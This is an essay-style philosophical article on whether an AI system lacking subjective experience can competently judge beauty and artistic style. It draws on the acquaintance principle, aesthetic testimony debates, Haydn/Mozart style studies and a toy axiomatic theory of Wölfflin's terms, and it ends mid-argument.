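# Whether a System Without Subjective Experience Can Competently Discuss Aesthetic Qualities and Artistic Style

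## What aesthetic competence, style and subjective experience mean

Aesthetic competence is the ability to say true and discerning things about qualities such as beauty, grace and garishness, and about how one maker's work differs from another's. Philosophers disagree about whether a system that feels nothing could have it. The doubt dates back to the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), David Hume and Immanuel Kant both based judgements of beauty on felt pleasure. On such an account, a system without feelings seems to have no basis for judging beauty. The matter became practical when AI systems began to write fluently about paintings, quartets and proofs. The question is what would follow if a system had no subjective experience, so one can work on it without deciding whether any existing AI system is conscious.

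### Experience, discrimination and pleasure

Someone who complains that a machine "has no feeling for music" may mean that it has no experiences, that it cannot tell good phrasing from bad, or that it enjoys nothing. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

Subjective experience is the hardest of the three terms to define. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, uses the term "phenomenal consciousness" and says a state has it when there is something "it is like" to be in that state. He concedes that he cannot give a non-circular definition and instead points to examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling and being in pain.

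Perceptual discrimination is the ability to tell things apart, such as an oboe from a clarinet or one blue from another. A paint shop's colour-matching device distinguishes colours better than most customers do, and nobody credits it with experience. Blindsight suggests that people can also discriminate without experience. After damage to the first stage of visual processing in the brain, patients say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet Block reports that they can often guess with high accuracy whether an experimenter flashed an X or an O there. This evidence is limited, because the patients only choose between a few options and cannot draw freely on the information in reasoning or conversation, as they would need to do to discuss a painting.

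Taking pleasure in a work is also distinct from perceiving it. A listener can follow every note of a quartet and be bored, and people with musical anhedonia get little or no pleasure from music although they enjoy other things normally. Philosophers disagree about how much pleasure matters to aesthetic judgement. Kant held that a judgement of beauty rests on pleasure. Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which shaped most later work on the subject, uses "taste" to mean an ability to notice or discern things, and leaves personal liking out. Sackris and Larsen point out in *Are there “aesthetic” judgments?* that the philosopher Dominic Lopes rejects the tie to pleasure outright. A lack of pleasure may or may not disqualify a judge, but everyone would agree that someone who could not discriminate at all could not judge competently. Felt aesthetic experience, which is what people most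 often deny that machines have, is subjective experience of a work's aesthetic qualities, including any pleasure or emotion that the work causes.

### Three different lacks

A critic who has never seen Velázquez's *Las Meninas* in person lacks acquaintance with one work. She has seen plenty of other paintings, and she could go to Madrid to see this one. Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle concerns situations like hers. It is the principle that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects.

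A man blind from birth lacks a whole sense, and a person with musical anhedonia lacks one kind of pleasure. Neither can gain the missing experience through travel. But both have a lifetime of other experience, such as touch, moods and the pleasure of food or company, which they can use to work out what other people mean when they call a colour warm or a melody consoling.

A being with no experience at all would have nothing of the kind to work from. One imagined example is the philosophical zombie, which is physically and behaviourally just like a person but has no subjective experience. Block asks why there could not be brains that function just as ours do but whose owners had "no experience at all", though he adds that he is not saying there could be.

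Arguments about machines often treat evidence about one of these lacks as evidence about another. If a woman blind from birth describes colours well, her success shows that a speaker can do this without colour experience, but not that a speaker could do it without any experience. An AI system may also have a combination of abilities and lacks that no human critic has. Given a photograph of *Las Meninas*, it has processed an image that the untravelled critic may never have seen, yet it may experience nothing.

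### Aesthetic terms

Suppose three visitors describe the same late landscape by Vincent van Gogh. One says it has short brushstrokes, another says it is restless, and the third says it is beautiful.

Anyone with normal eyesight can check a painting's brushstrokes, but calling the painting "restless" takes taste or perceptiveness, which makes "restless" an aesthetic term in Sibley's sense. Some aesthetic terms, such as "graceful", "dainty" and "garish", are used almost only to describe aesthetic qualities. Others, such as "dynamic", "melancholy" and "restless", entered criticism as metaphors and became standard there. *Aesthetic Realism And Metaphor* (2009) gives a musical example of the contrast between aesthetic and non-aesthetic remarks, comparing the remark that a composition is vibrant with the remark that it has a quick tempo and much staccato. Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic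 features. A painting is restless because of features like its brushstrokes, so a listener is always entitled to ask which features make it restless, even if the critic struggles to answer.

Calling a painting beautiful judges it overall but gives very little information about what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls judgements of beauty and ugliness "verdictive" and judgements of elegance, delicacy or dumpiness "substantive". It proposes that substantive judgements describe ways of being beautiful or ugly, so finding a pattern elegant means finding it beautiful in some respect. A known difficulty for this proposal is Jerrold Levinson's example "starkly grim", which seems to describe a work without praising or blaming it. "Restless" seems similar, because restlessness may suit a painting of a storm but spoil an altarpiece.

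Many aesthetic terms mix description with attitude. According to *Normativity and Thick Aesthetic Concepts* (2016), Sibley later held that speakers who use a certain class of these terms both ascribe a property to the object and express approval or disapproval of that property. "Garish" is a clear example. A system without feelings might identify the property correctly every time, and it would still be unclear whether it had any attitude to express.

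Sackris and Larsen do not accept that this vocabulary marks off a special kind of judgement. They argue that philosophers have offered lists of examples when they needed a definition, and that nobody has explained how calling an arch graceful differs in kind from calling it affordable. If they are right, the case for treating machine talk about grace as a special problem is much weaker, though one could still ask whether calling something graceful requires experience in a way that calling it affordable plainly does not.

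### Style

A style is a recurring way of making or doing something that marks a person, school or period. A style generalisation is a claim about how the work of one maker or group typically differs from that of another. The word "typically" matters, because a single exception does not refute such a claim. Some examples:

- In painting, Georges Seurat in his mature work builds surfaces from small separate dots of colour, where Claude Monet uses looser strokes of varied length.
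- In music, Joseph Haydn more often than Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart builds the opening section of a sonata movement from a single theme. The musicologists John Harutunian and Charles Rosen both make this claim, which Kempfert and Wong (2018), in *Where Does Haydn End and Mozart Begin?*, set out to turn into something a computer could measure.
- In mathematics, Richard Dedekind worked on the theory of algebraic numbers through general concepts, and Leopold Kronecker through explicit computation, a contrast that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Style* (2009) lists among its main examples.

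Comparisons of this kind are easier to interpret when the artists worked in the same form. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) compares Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven and Schubert in two related forms, so that the differences it finds should come from the composers and not from the rules of the form. Some of those differences may still come from the period, since Schubert was born about sixty-five years after Haydn.

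A work can also have the features of a style without having its merits. Sibley remarks that a failed picture in the manner of Degas may resemble a successful one more closely in line, colour and technique than either resembles a successful Fragonard.

### Four grades of competence

Discussing art well involves several abilities, and a system might have some without the others. They can be separated into four grades: recognising a style, generalising about it, evaluating a work, and appreciating it. At any grade, competence has to carry over to works the speaker has not read about, since otherwise reciting a memorised programme note would count as competence. The string quartets of Haydn and Mozart, whom many listeners cannot tell apart, provide an example of each grade.

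**Recognising.** The statement "This movement is by Haydn" is right if Haydn wrote the movement, and historical records usually settle that. Kempfert and Wong cite an informal online quiz on telling Haydn from Mozart, in which even the most musically experienced group of users averaged no more than 67%. Their own statistical model reached 84% on 107 movements, split almost evenly between the two composers. It used fewer than ten measurements, chosen from 1,182 candidates and based only on the pitches and note lengths in the scores. On a larger set of 285 movements it reached 82%, but 203 of those are by Haydn, so a program that always answered "Haydn" would have scored 71%. The comparison with the quiz is also imperfect, because the quiz-takers were not a representative sample and the model had the advantage of being fitted to the other labelled movements before each test. Even so, a formula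 with fewer than ten inputs can recognise a composer's style fairly well, although it is very unlikely to have subjective experience.

An example of **generalising** is the claim that Haydn builds his expositions (the opening sections of movements in sonata form) from one theme more often than Mozart does. The claim is right if the proportion of expositions built this way is higher in Haydn's works than in Mozart's. Kempfert and Wong measured how closely the opening notes of each instrument's part return within the first half of the movement, and found that their model seldom selected these measurements as useful for telling the composers apart. This falls well short of refuting Harutunian and Rosen, because the method compares short runs of notes within a single part and so would miss a theme that passes from the violin to the cello.

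Generalisations that contain aesthetic terms are harder to check. Scholars often call Mozart's music more "operatic" than Haydn's. Kempfert and Wong looked for signs of drama and expressiveness in the size and direction of melodic leaps and in the frequency of minor thirds, an interval that contributes to a sad sound. A computer can count minor thirds, but somebody first had to judge whether that count captures what a listener means by "expressive".

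**Evaluating.** After hearing quartets that Mozart had dedicated to him, Haydn told Mozart's father that his son was "the greatest composer known to me either in person or by name". Philosophers disagree about what would make such a verdict right. On the Kantian view, someone who gives it claims that it is correct for everyone, unlike someone who says that a certain wine is nice. Ordinary people may not share that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022) describes a survey, with more than two thousand responses from 19 countries, about an imagined quarrel over whether something is beautiful. In every population, the least popular answer was that one party is right and the other wrong. Critics have questioned the survey, and defenders of correctness reply that people who deny it in theory still make judgements of beauty, and act on them, as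 if some were better than others. For most purposes, a weaker standard is enough. We can ask how well a verdict is supported by what is in the work and by the comparisons the judge can make, and Haydn's was about as well supported as a verdict on quartets can be.

**Appreciating.** Hamilton notes in *Aesthetic and Artistic Verdicts* that philosophers have used "appreciation" for description, interpretation and evaluation. In the narrower sense used here, to appreciate a work is to take in its qualities and value it for them as one does so. A listener might say of Mozart's "Dissonance" quartet, "The murky slow opening makes the arrival of the bright C major a delight." The remark is right only if the music does what the listener describes and the listener responded to it that way. If appreciation has to be felt, a system without experience fails at this grade by definition, and the more interesting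 question is whether competence at the other grades depends on appreciation.

The grades do not form a strict ladder. A concertgoer may love the "Dissonance" quartet and have no idea who wrote it.

### How language models learn about art

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and have the model predict each word or piece of a word from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions, to make the actual continuation more probable. The writing includes reviews, exhibition catalogues, music lessons and arguments about proofs, so the model learns which works people call restless and what reasons they give. Developers then train it further on example answers, people's ratings of its replies and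 tasks with checkable results. A multimodal model also takes in images or sound. Typically, software cuts a picture into small patches, or a recording into short slices, and converts each into a list of numbers. The model then learns which visual or audible patterns go with which words from pairs such as a photograph and its caption. A model trained only on text has therefore learned about Van Gogh's landscapes from what people wrote about them, while a multimodal model may also have processed the pictures, though it too learned the word "restless" from people.

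### Three positions

Philosophers and critics who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what a system without experience could do. One view is that aesthetic judgement requires first-hand experience, so such a system could produce the words of a judgement but could not judge. Another is that it is enough to grasp how aesthetic terms relate to one another and to descriptions of works, much as a mathematician can reason correctly from axioms without picturing what they are about. A third is that the system can say true and even discerning things, but its competence derives from the people whose felt responses shaped the words it learned.

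## The view that aesthetic judgement needs first-hand experience

Kant argues in section 33 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that other people's pleasure in something proves nothing about its beauty and can never be the basis for judging it beautiful. If a listener finds a poem dull and a hundred people tell him it is beautiful, he may wonder whether he has read enough poetry to trust his own taste, or he may pretend to like the poem, but their praise "will not force his innermost agreement".

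Kant also denies that the listener can rely on a rule, such as that poems with certain features are beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* quotes the French critic Jean-Baptiste Dubos, who made a similar point about stew before Kant. People judge whether a ragout is good by tasting it, not by working it out from the proportions of its ingredients.

If Kant is right on both counts, a system that feels nothing has no basis for a judgement of beauty. It has no pleasure of its own, so it can rely only on what people have said about works and on patterns that connect the features of works with people's praise. Kant holds that neither can support such a judgement.

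Ordinary speech provides some evidence for this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) explains, people readily repeat on hearsay that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, but something seems wrong when a person who has never seen Picasso's *Guernica* calls it harrowing. Speakers can usually cancel a misleading suggestion by adding a few words, as in "Jill has four cars, and possibly more". Adding "but I haven't seen it" here only makes the remark sound odder.

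In philosophy, "aesthetic testimony" means another person's bare word that a work has some aesthetic quality. Pessimists hold that nobody should form aesthetic judgements on that basis, while optimists hold that people sometimes may.

### The acquaintance principle

Richard Wollheim gave the pessimists' view its best-known form in *Art and Its Objects*. Under his acquaintance principle, judgements of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience and can be passed from one person to another only "within very narrow limits". He presented this as a principle most people in the field already accepted. Konigsberg (2012), in *The Acquaintance Principle, Aesthetic Autonomy, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, points out that the principle can be a claim about beliefs or about experiences. Philosophers have also disagreed about what sort of mistake a person makes by breaking it.

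Philip Pettit and Malcolm Budd both take the principle to mean that someone who has not experienced a dance cannot know that it is graceful. Pettit accepts this and Budd rejects it. Michael Tanner defends the principle by arguing that a person without the experience does not even understand the word. Budd replies that this asks for too much. Understanding the statement that a neighbour's car is green may require having seen green things, but it does not require having seen that car's exact shade. Similarly, someone with a general grasp of beauty can learn from others that an unseen building is beautiful, although Budd thinks words cannot convey an appreciation of the particular form its beauty takes. His reply helps to show that a critic can know a building is beautiful without seeing it. It gives much less support to a being that has never experienced anything as beautiful, because the comparison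 with green allows that some experience of the quality may be necessary.

Robert Hopkins thinks it can be wrong to believe that a film is great on a trustworthy expert's word, even when that word puts you in a position to know it. One rule that would explain this is that nobody has a right to an aesthetic belief without grasping its aesthetic grounds, meaning the facts that make it true. Suppose a friend tells you that a Van Gogh landscape is restless because of its short brushstrokes. You can now state the reason, but you may not grasp it. Many of Seurat's paintings also consist of small touches of paint yet are very still, so you would need to see how these strokes make this picture restless. Critics object that a belief should be judged only by its truth and the evidence for it, so no further rule could make it wrong. Hopkins replies that further rules apply to some familiar beliefs, though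 his opponents dispute the examples. Even if his rule is right, it excludes a system without experience only if there is no other way to grasp aesthetic grounds.

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that people ought to reach their aesthetic judgements through their own faculties and abilities. If people only wanted the right verdict on a painting, they would ask the best critic and adopt the answer, yet we expect them to work it out for themselves. Nguyen explains this by comparing appreciation to a game. Taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon would defeat the purpose of running it. Nguyen's autonomy principle differs from Hopkins's rule in requiring people only to try to grasp the reasons, not to succeed. One objection is that hearing a verdict does not have to end the activity, since a novice who learns that a quartet is magnificent may listen to it more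 closely.

The autonomy principle is weaker than it seems as an argument against machines. Taking the taxi is a mistake for the runner because she gains something from running, but a courier delivering a parcel to the finish line does nothing wrong by taking the taxi. Likewise, a system that gains nothing from appreciating art would miss nothing by deferring to critics, and what it said might still be correct.

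Others hold that the principle concerns a kind of judgement distinct from belief. In *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, Lopes asks why a photograph of the Nakasendo, an old highway in Japan, lets you judge that the road is beautiful when the sentence "The Nakasendo is beautiful" does not. He answers that a photograph can show the road's beauty only by showing the twists and turns that make it look beautiful, whereas a sentence can state that it is beautiful without describing them. He reserves the term "aesthetic judgement" for a state that represents a quality through the features that seem to produce it, as seeing does. An "aesthetic belief" can represent the quality alone. People can acquire such beliefs from others and use them to plan a holiday. Keren Gorodeisky and Eric Marcus similarly hold that an aesthetic judgement is normally a state of appreciation, although people sometimes use the same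 words to express a mere belief.

If judging means appreciating, the principle is close to true by definition, since hardly anyone thinks that testimony alone can make a person appreciate a painting. A system that felt nothing could then make no aesthetic judgements of this kind, but it might hold many true aesthetic beliefs, which would let it recognise, generalise and even evaluate in many cases. Lopes's version is less restrictive because he defines a judgement by what it represents and how it represents it. A system that detected the grace of a line from its curve might therefore qualify, whether or not it felt anything.

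### Reproductions, conceptual art and critics

Taken literally, Wollheim's principle would rule out judging *Las Meninas* from a good photograph, which people do constantly. Paisley Livingston therefore allows for surrogates, objects that present enough of the original's relevant features. There is some evidence that photographs can do this. Lopes cites a review of eight studies which found that people's ratings of scenery from photographs were similar to those other people gave on the spot. Photographs of paintings lose some things that matter, such as size and texture, but almost everyone in the debate now accepts surrogates within limits.

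Under this amendment, a multimodal model given a photograph of *Las Meninas* has the same surrogate for the painting as a reader with an exhibition catalogue. The model therefore has some access to the work, so if it still cannot judge the painting, the reason must be that it does not experience the photograph.

Louise Hanson argues from conceptual art that a description can be enough for judging artistic value. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, for example, is a urinal that he signed and submitted to an exhibition, and many people feel able to assess it from that description alone. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, replies that artistic judgements differ from aesthetic ones, and that the acquaintance principle covers only the aesthetic ones. A reader can learn from a book that *Fountain* is a seminal work, but this is a fact about the history of art.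 Sauchelli adds that if a conceptual work is partly an idea, an accurate paraphrase of the idea may be a surrogate for the work. Hanson argues that descriptions cannot be surrogates because they do not look or sound like the things they describe. Sauchelli responds that an English translation of Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice* sounds nothing like the German but still gives its readers many of the book's aesthetic qualities.

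The reply about conceptual art seems sound, but it has a consequence for Kant's poem. A poem consists of words, so a language model that processes those words has the work itself and does not depend on anyone's testimony about it. Someone who denies that the model can judge the poem has to hold that judgement requires conscious experience of the words, and the contrast between first-hand and second-hand does not establish that. Philosophers in this debate were writing about people, who normally experience a poem when they read it, so they had little reason to ask whether judgement depends on the reading or the experience.

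The most familiar objection is that everyone relies on critics. People choose films by their reviews and sometimes spend a good deal of money on a friend's recommendation, which would be odd if they had learned nothing about the film's quality. Hopkins answers that the rule against relying on testimony lapses when a person has to choose and has nothing else to go on, and that it applies again once she has seen the film. Some optimists think that no special rule is needed. Aaron Meskin thinks we are cautious because the witnesses are poor, since people who talk about art are unusually likely to be snobs or to lack the necessary education. Jon Robson argues in *Norms of Belief and Norms of Assertion in Aesthetics* that second-hand remarks about *Guernica* sound odd because they mislead listeners about where the speaker's opinion came from. The mistake would then be in making the remark, not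 in believing it.

Nguyen (2017), in *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, describes two cases that neither explanation seems to fit. A rich man buys a Turner because experts assure him that it is beautiful. He has studied it for a long time and sees nothing in it, but he hangs it in his bedroom for the rest of his life, confident that the room is now more beautiful. Nguyen thinks this is ridiculous. But if the same man runs a small museum and hangs the Turner there for the same reason, he is acting sensibly. Meskin's explanation predicts no difference, because the experts are equally reliable in both cases. Robson's seems to predict the wrong difference, because a painting in a private bedroom gives nobody a false impression of its owner's taste.

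Nguyen's own explanation is that experts can tell us that a painting merits being found beautiful, which is what a museum needs, but a person can know that it is beautiful only if they have also found it so. If this is correct, a system without feelings could know that a painting merits being found beautiful but never that it is beautiful.

Intuitions about where a man should hang a Turner seem limited support for such a striking result. Nguyen expects some readers not to share the subtler ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that ordinary people are more sceptical than philosophers of both testimony and aesthetic judgement in general. If so, philosophers' intuitions may exaggerate the contrast between beauty and other subjects. *My Delicate Taste* makes a stronger case for optimism, arguing that none of the main arguments for pessimism succeeds, although pessimism's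 intuitive appeal still needs an explanation.

### Sauchelli's qualified principle

Sauchelli's defence depends on distinguishing experience of an object from experience of a property. According to "object-acquaintance", you must have experienced a requiem, or a surrogate for it, to judge that requiem. According to "property-acquaintance", you must have experienced solemnity, or something sufficiently like it, to make judgements about solemnity. Someone who has sat through many solemn ceremonies but never heard Mozart's Requiem meets only the second condition. Sauchelli thinks objections may defeat object-acquaintance without defeating property-acquaintance.

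Robson argues that descriptions can give us some idea of the particular way an unheard work is beautiful. Learning that a piece is a requiem and not a lullaby already tells us something. Sauchelli grants this but replies that understanding the word "requiem" partly involves knowing what solemn and mournful music is like, so a person who had never experienced anything of the kind could not draw the right conclusion from the label.

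To support this, Sauchelli compares such a person with Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Similarly, a person who had never experienced elegance could hear a full account of someone's clothes and manners and still have only part of the concept. Sauchelli adds that it would be rational to trust this person less. Few readers would rely on a critic of horror films who had never felt the emotions such films are meant to cause.

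The comparison supports the claim that something is missing, but it does not show that the missing part is necessary for getting things right. With suitable instruments, Mary could say which tomatoes are red and explain why some reds look brighter than others. Similarly, it makes sense to be wary of a fearless horror critic at first, and then to check the reviews against the films. If the critic identified the frightening scenes and correctly explained what made them frightening, there would be less reason for distrust. Sauchelli also attributes the need for experience to the contingent way we form such concepts. That leaves open whether a system built differently could acquire enough of the concept in another way, even if it could not acquire the felt part.

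*Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* gives an example more favourable to the principle. A machine copies a film critic named Quaid, leaving one Quaid on Earth and an exact duplicate on Mars. The Martian Quaid visits the volcano Olympus Mons and reports that it is beautiful. The Quaid on Earth can reasonably believe him, because he knows that he would have reacted in the same way, but he does not fully understand what makes the volcano beautiful. The paper concludes that testimony works better the more the two people's tastes and concepts overlap. If the overlap has to be in feeling, a system that shared no felt responses with its informants would be poorly placed to gain aesthetic understanding from them. However, the two Quaids share everything, including their ability to discriminate, so the example cannot show which part of the overlap matters.

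### Mental imagery

A description can also make a listener picture the work. In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Nanay (2025) gives the example of a plain black square canvas by Kazimir Malevich. Once you know its size and exact shade, you can form some experience of it and judge it on that basis.

The standard objection, which goes back to Jean-Paul Sartre, is that we learn nothing from imagining because we find in the image only what we put there. Imagining a painting supposedly cannot surprise us the way looking at one can. Nanay answers by distinguishing imagination, which we do on purpose, from mental imagery, which is perceptual processing that sensory input does not directly trigger. Imagery often arises without our intending it, and it can surprise us. If someone asks how much paper you need to wrap a 20 by 20 by 3 centimetre box of chocolates, the answer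 that comes to mind may be larger than you expected. Similarly, if someone mentions portobello mushroom ice cream, you may find that you have already formed a view. Nanay therefore widens the acquaintance principle so that a judgement about a work requires either perceiving it or having mental imagery of it.

This version supports the need for experience only weakly, for two reasons. First, Nanay holds that hearing a description always triggers imagery, so the widened principle excludes very little except verdicts given without a description. Second, Nanay says that the imagery need not be conscious. If unconscious imagery is enough, a judge needs a certain kind of perceptual processing, and it is an open question whether a system could have that without subjective experience. Nanay does not draw this conclusion, and the examples all involve people, whose imagery draws on years of conscious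 seeing and tasting.

### Whether the principle covers styles

Wollheim's principle concerns the value of particular objects. Generalisations about style cover many works and often describe them without evaluating them. One example is the claim that Haydn builds his expositions from one theme more often than Mozart does. Anyone who reads music can count the themes, or learn the result from someone who has, and the principle gives no reason to object to either. Even specialists take a good deal on trust, since Haydn wrote more than sixty quartets and over a hundred symphonies, and few people who generalise about him have listened carefully to them all.

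Generalisations in aesthetic terms are harder to classify. A listener who says that Haydn's quartets are wittier than Mozart's does not need to have heard every quartet, because experience of some works in a style prepares a person for the others. Sauchelli makes this point about Titian. Seeing how Titian balances the twisting bodies in *Diana and Actaeon*, which react to an event on the left, gives a reasonably good idea of how he achieves balance in *Diana and Callisto*. So for such generalisations, object-acquaintance requires, at most, experience of a fair sample.

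A better argument is that knowing a style takes experience of it. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* uses the phrase "snappy dialogue in the style of *Reservoir Dogs*". Someone who has never seen Quentin Tarantino's film understands "snappy" but not the rest of the phrase, because understanding the rest partly means being able to recognise such dialogue, and a summary of the film does not teach that. This seems right about people who have only a summary. But they lack the ability to recognise the style, and a system may have that ability without feeling anything. Kempfert and Wong's statistical model recognised Haydn's style fairly well, and it worked from the scores, as a reader of Tarantino's dialogue would work from the lines. So the argument shows that a speaker needs examples of the style, but not that the speaker must experience them.

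People also accept the value of a whole style on testimony. In another of Nguyen's cases, a parent hears nothing worthwhile in rap, however many albums his child plays him. A friend who is a professor of music theory tells him that rap is a complicated and valuable form, and he pays for the child to study it. Nguyen concludes that the parent has acquired a belief about aesthetic value at second hand, and that this belief has overruled his own listening. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* suggests instead that the parent may simply be deferring to an expert, as is sensible when he has to decide something he does not understand. On this view, if he really believed that rap was valuable, he would be disposed to enjoy it or to notice some of its merits. That is a demanding test of belief, since plenty of people are sure that chess grandmasters play brilliant moves without being able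 to see what is brilliant about them.

### Apelles and the lost painters

Apelles, who painted for Alexander the Great in the fourth century BC, had perhaps the highest reputation of any painter in antiquity. None of his work survives, so historians discuss his style from texts, above all the *Natural History* of Pliny the Elder, a Roman author of the first century AD. According to Pliny, Apelles claimed that no other painter equalled him in grace, but admitted that Melanthius was better at arranging figures and Asclepiodorus at judging the distances between them. He considered Protogenes his equal or better in everything except knowing when to stop working on a picture. Pliny adds that Apelles used only four colours and covered his finished paintings with a thin dark varnish. Quintilian, a slightly later Roman teacher of rhetoric, likewise credits Protogenes with care and Apelles with talent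 and grace.

From these passages a modern historian can conclude that Apelles's paintings were more graceful and less laboured than those of Protogenes. This is an aesthetic generalisation about two painters' styles, made by someone who has never seen a picture by either. Few people would think the conclusion improper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for this reason, Brian Laetz and others use lost works as evidence for optimism.

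A pessimist could answer that the historian is really reporting a reputation. People who say that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman of the ancient world presumably mean that she was famous for her beauty, since nobody can compare her with millions of forgotten women. The same could be true of the claim that Apelles was the greatest Greek painter. It is less plausible for the contrast with Protogenes. If a historian suspected that Pliny was repeating a stock opposition between natural grace and hard work, which ancient writers also applied to orators, she would doubt that the paintings differed in this way, but not that people said they did. So her original claim was about the paintings.

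Hopkins could say instead that his rule does not apply to works that no longer exist, but he would have to explain why the loss of the paintings entitles anyone to a belief that would be improper if they had survived. Gorodeisky and Marcus can more easily answer that the historian has a belief about the grace of Apelles's paintings but does not appreciate it, and nor does anyone else alive. That seems correct, and the historian can still generalise competently.

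The historian is much worse at recognising Apelles's work. If archaeologists dug up an unsigned panel by him, she could check it for the four colours and the varnish. But she could not recognise its grace as his, the way a connoisseur might recognise a Titian, because paintings can be graceful in many ways and the ancient texts do not convey which of them was Apelles's.

The example therefore shows that someone can generalise about a style without having experienced any work in it, but not that someone could do so without any experience at all. The historian has seen graceful dancers and overworked pictures. She has probably also seen rough substitutes for Apelles's paintings, such as the wall paintings in the Macedonian royal tombs at Vergina, which date from around his time, and Roman paintings and mosaics that may copy lost Greek originals. She draws on all of this when she interprets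 Pliny. Pliny's account in turn goes back to people who had seen the panels, some of which still hung in Rome in his day.

Sauchelli's property-acquaintance is compatible with the example, since the historian knows from experience what grace is like. A counterexample would need a speaker who had never experienced grace in anything but could do more than repeat Pliny, for instance by working out which of two newly described painters was closer to Apelles, or noticing that one of the anecdotes about Apelles does not fit the rest.

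## The view that relations between terms are enough, as in axiomatic reasoning

A geometer can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles without picturing a triangle, and a computer can check the proof. Both rely only on how the axioms relate terms such as "point", "line" and "angle". Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that much of the meaning of ordinary words also lies in their relations to other words. If aesthetic terms work this way, a speaker who had never experienced grace in anything could still reason correctly about which of two painters was more graceful. Sauchelli's requirement that people have experienced a property in order to judge it would then be too strong.

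### Hilbert's axioms and Frege's objection

In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), the mathematician David Hilbert gave axioms for Euclidean geometry without first explaining what points and lines are. Euclid had tried to explain them, describing a point as "that which has no part". For Hilbert, points and lines are whatever satisfies the axioms. Philosophers call this method implicit definition. The terms get their meaning only from the axioms that relate them to one another.

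The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) gives the example of a theory with two axioms, that there are at least two points and that every point lies on at least two lines. The points could be people, the lines clubs, and "lies on" could mean "belongs to", as long as there are at least two people and each belongs to at least two clubs. The axioms define a pattern, and anything that fits it satisfies them.

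Hilbert used this freedom to show that his axioms do not contradict one another. He reinterpreted points as pairs of numbers and lines as ratios of numbers, so that each axiom became a true statement about numbers. A contradiction among the axioms would therefore be a contradiction in the theory of numbers, which mathematicians trust. In a letter of December 1899, he told Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, that the basic elements could be anything. If "love, law, chimney-sweep" stood in the relations that the axioms require, Pythagoras' theorem would be true of them.

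Frege held that an axiom of geometry expresses a thought about points, and that the same sentence expresses a different thought once "point" means a pair of numbers. He therefore thought Hilbert had changed the subject. He accepted that the axioms describe a general pattern but denied that they define what a point is, complaining that he could not tell from Hilbert's definitions whether his pocket watch was a point.

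Frege also believed that what follows from a statement depends on the content of its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". On Hilbert's approach they are consistent, because "nightmare" and "dream" could stand for two unrelated things. But anyone who knows what a nightmare is can see that the sentences conflict. Similarly, only someone who knows something about garishness can see that "The vase is garish" conflicts with "The vase has only pale, muted colours".

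Hilbert could reply that the theory needs another axiom, such as "Every nightmare is a dream" or "Nothing with only pale, muted colours is garish". For aesthetic terms, much depends on how far people can state the content of a word as relations to other words. Mathematicians mostly sided with Hilbert and adopted his approach, but they have the advantage of being able to write down all their axioms.

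### A toy theory of painterly and linear pictures

The Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin compared Renaissance and Baroque art in *Principles of Art History* (1915) using five pairs of opposed terms. Two of the pairs are enough to make a small theory of style. In a linear picture, clear outlines separate the figures, while in a painterly one the outlines blur and the brushstrokes are swift. In closed form, the picture balances its figures within the frame, while in open form the frame may cut figures off and the scene seems to continue outside it. These descriptions roughly follow the ones used to train people to rate paintings for *AI Art Neural Constellation* (2024).

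Suppose a system knows nothing about these terms except four axioms:

1. "More painterly than" is a strict order. No picture is more painterly than itself, and if A is more painterly than B and B is more painterly than C, then A is more painterly than C.
2. A is more linear than B exactly when B is more painterly than A.
3. If A is more linear than B, then A is more closed than B.
4. A is more open than B exactly when B is more closed than A.

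The system can now work out that the more painterly of two pictures is always the more open, which none of the axioms states. Suppose A is more painterly than B. Then B is more linear than A, because "more linear" is the converse of "more painterly". So B is also more closed than A, because whatever is more linear is more closed. Therefore A is more open than B, because "more open" is the converse of "more closed".

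Good reasoning also requires rejecting invalid inferences. The axioms do not imply that the more open of two pictures is always more painterly, since two equally painterly pictures could differ in openness. A system that made the valid inference and rejected the invalid one would be reasoning correctly about painterliness without having seen a picture.

Now exchange "painterly" with "linear" and "open" with "closed" everywhere in the theory.

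| Axiom | After the exchange | Why the result still holds |
|---|---|---|
| "More painterly" is a strict order | "More linear" is a strict order | A strict order is still a strict order when reversed |
| "More linear" is the converse of "more painterly" | "More painterly" is the converse of "more linear" | If one relation is the converse of another, the other is the converse of it |
| Whatever is more linear is more closed | Whatever is more painterly is more open | The system has just proved this |
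| "More open" is the converse of "more closed" | "More closed" is the converse of "more open" | Again, being a converse works both ways |

The exchange turns each axiom into a statement that is provable in the original theory. So if you take any proof in the theory and make the exchange in every line, you get a proof of the exchanged conclusion, which is therefore also a theorem.

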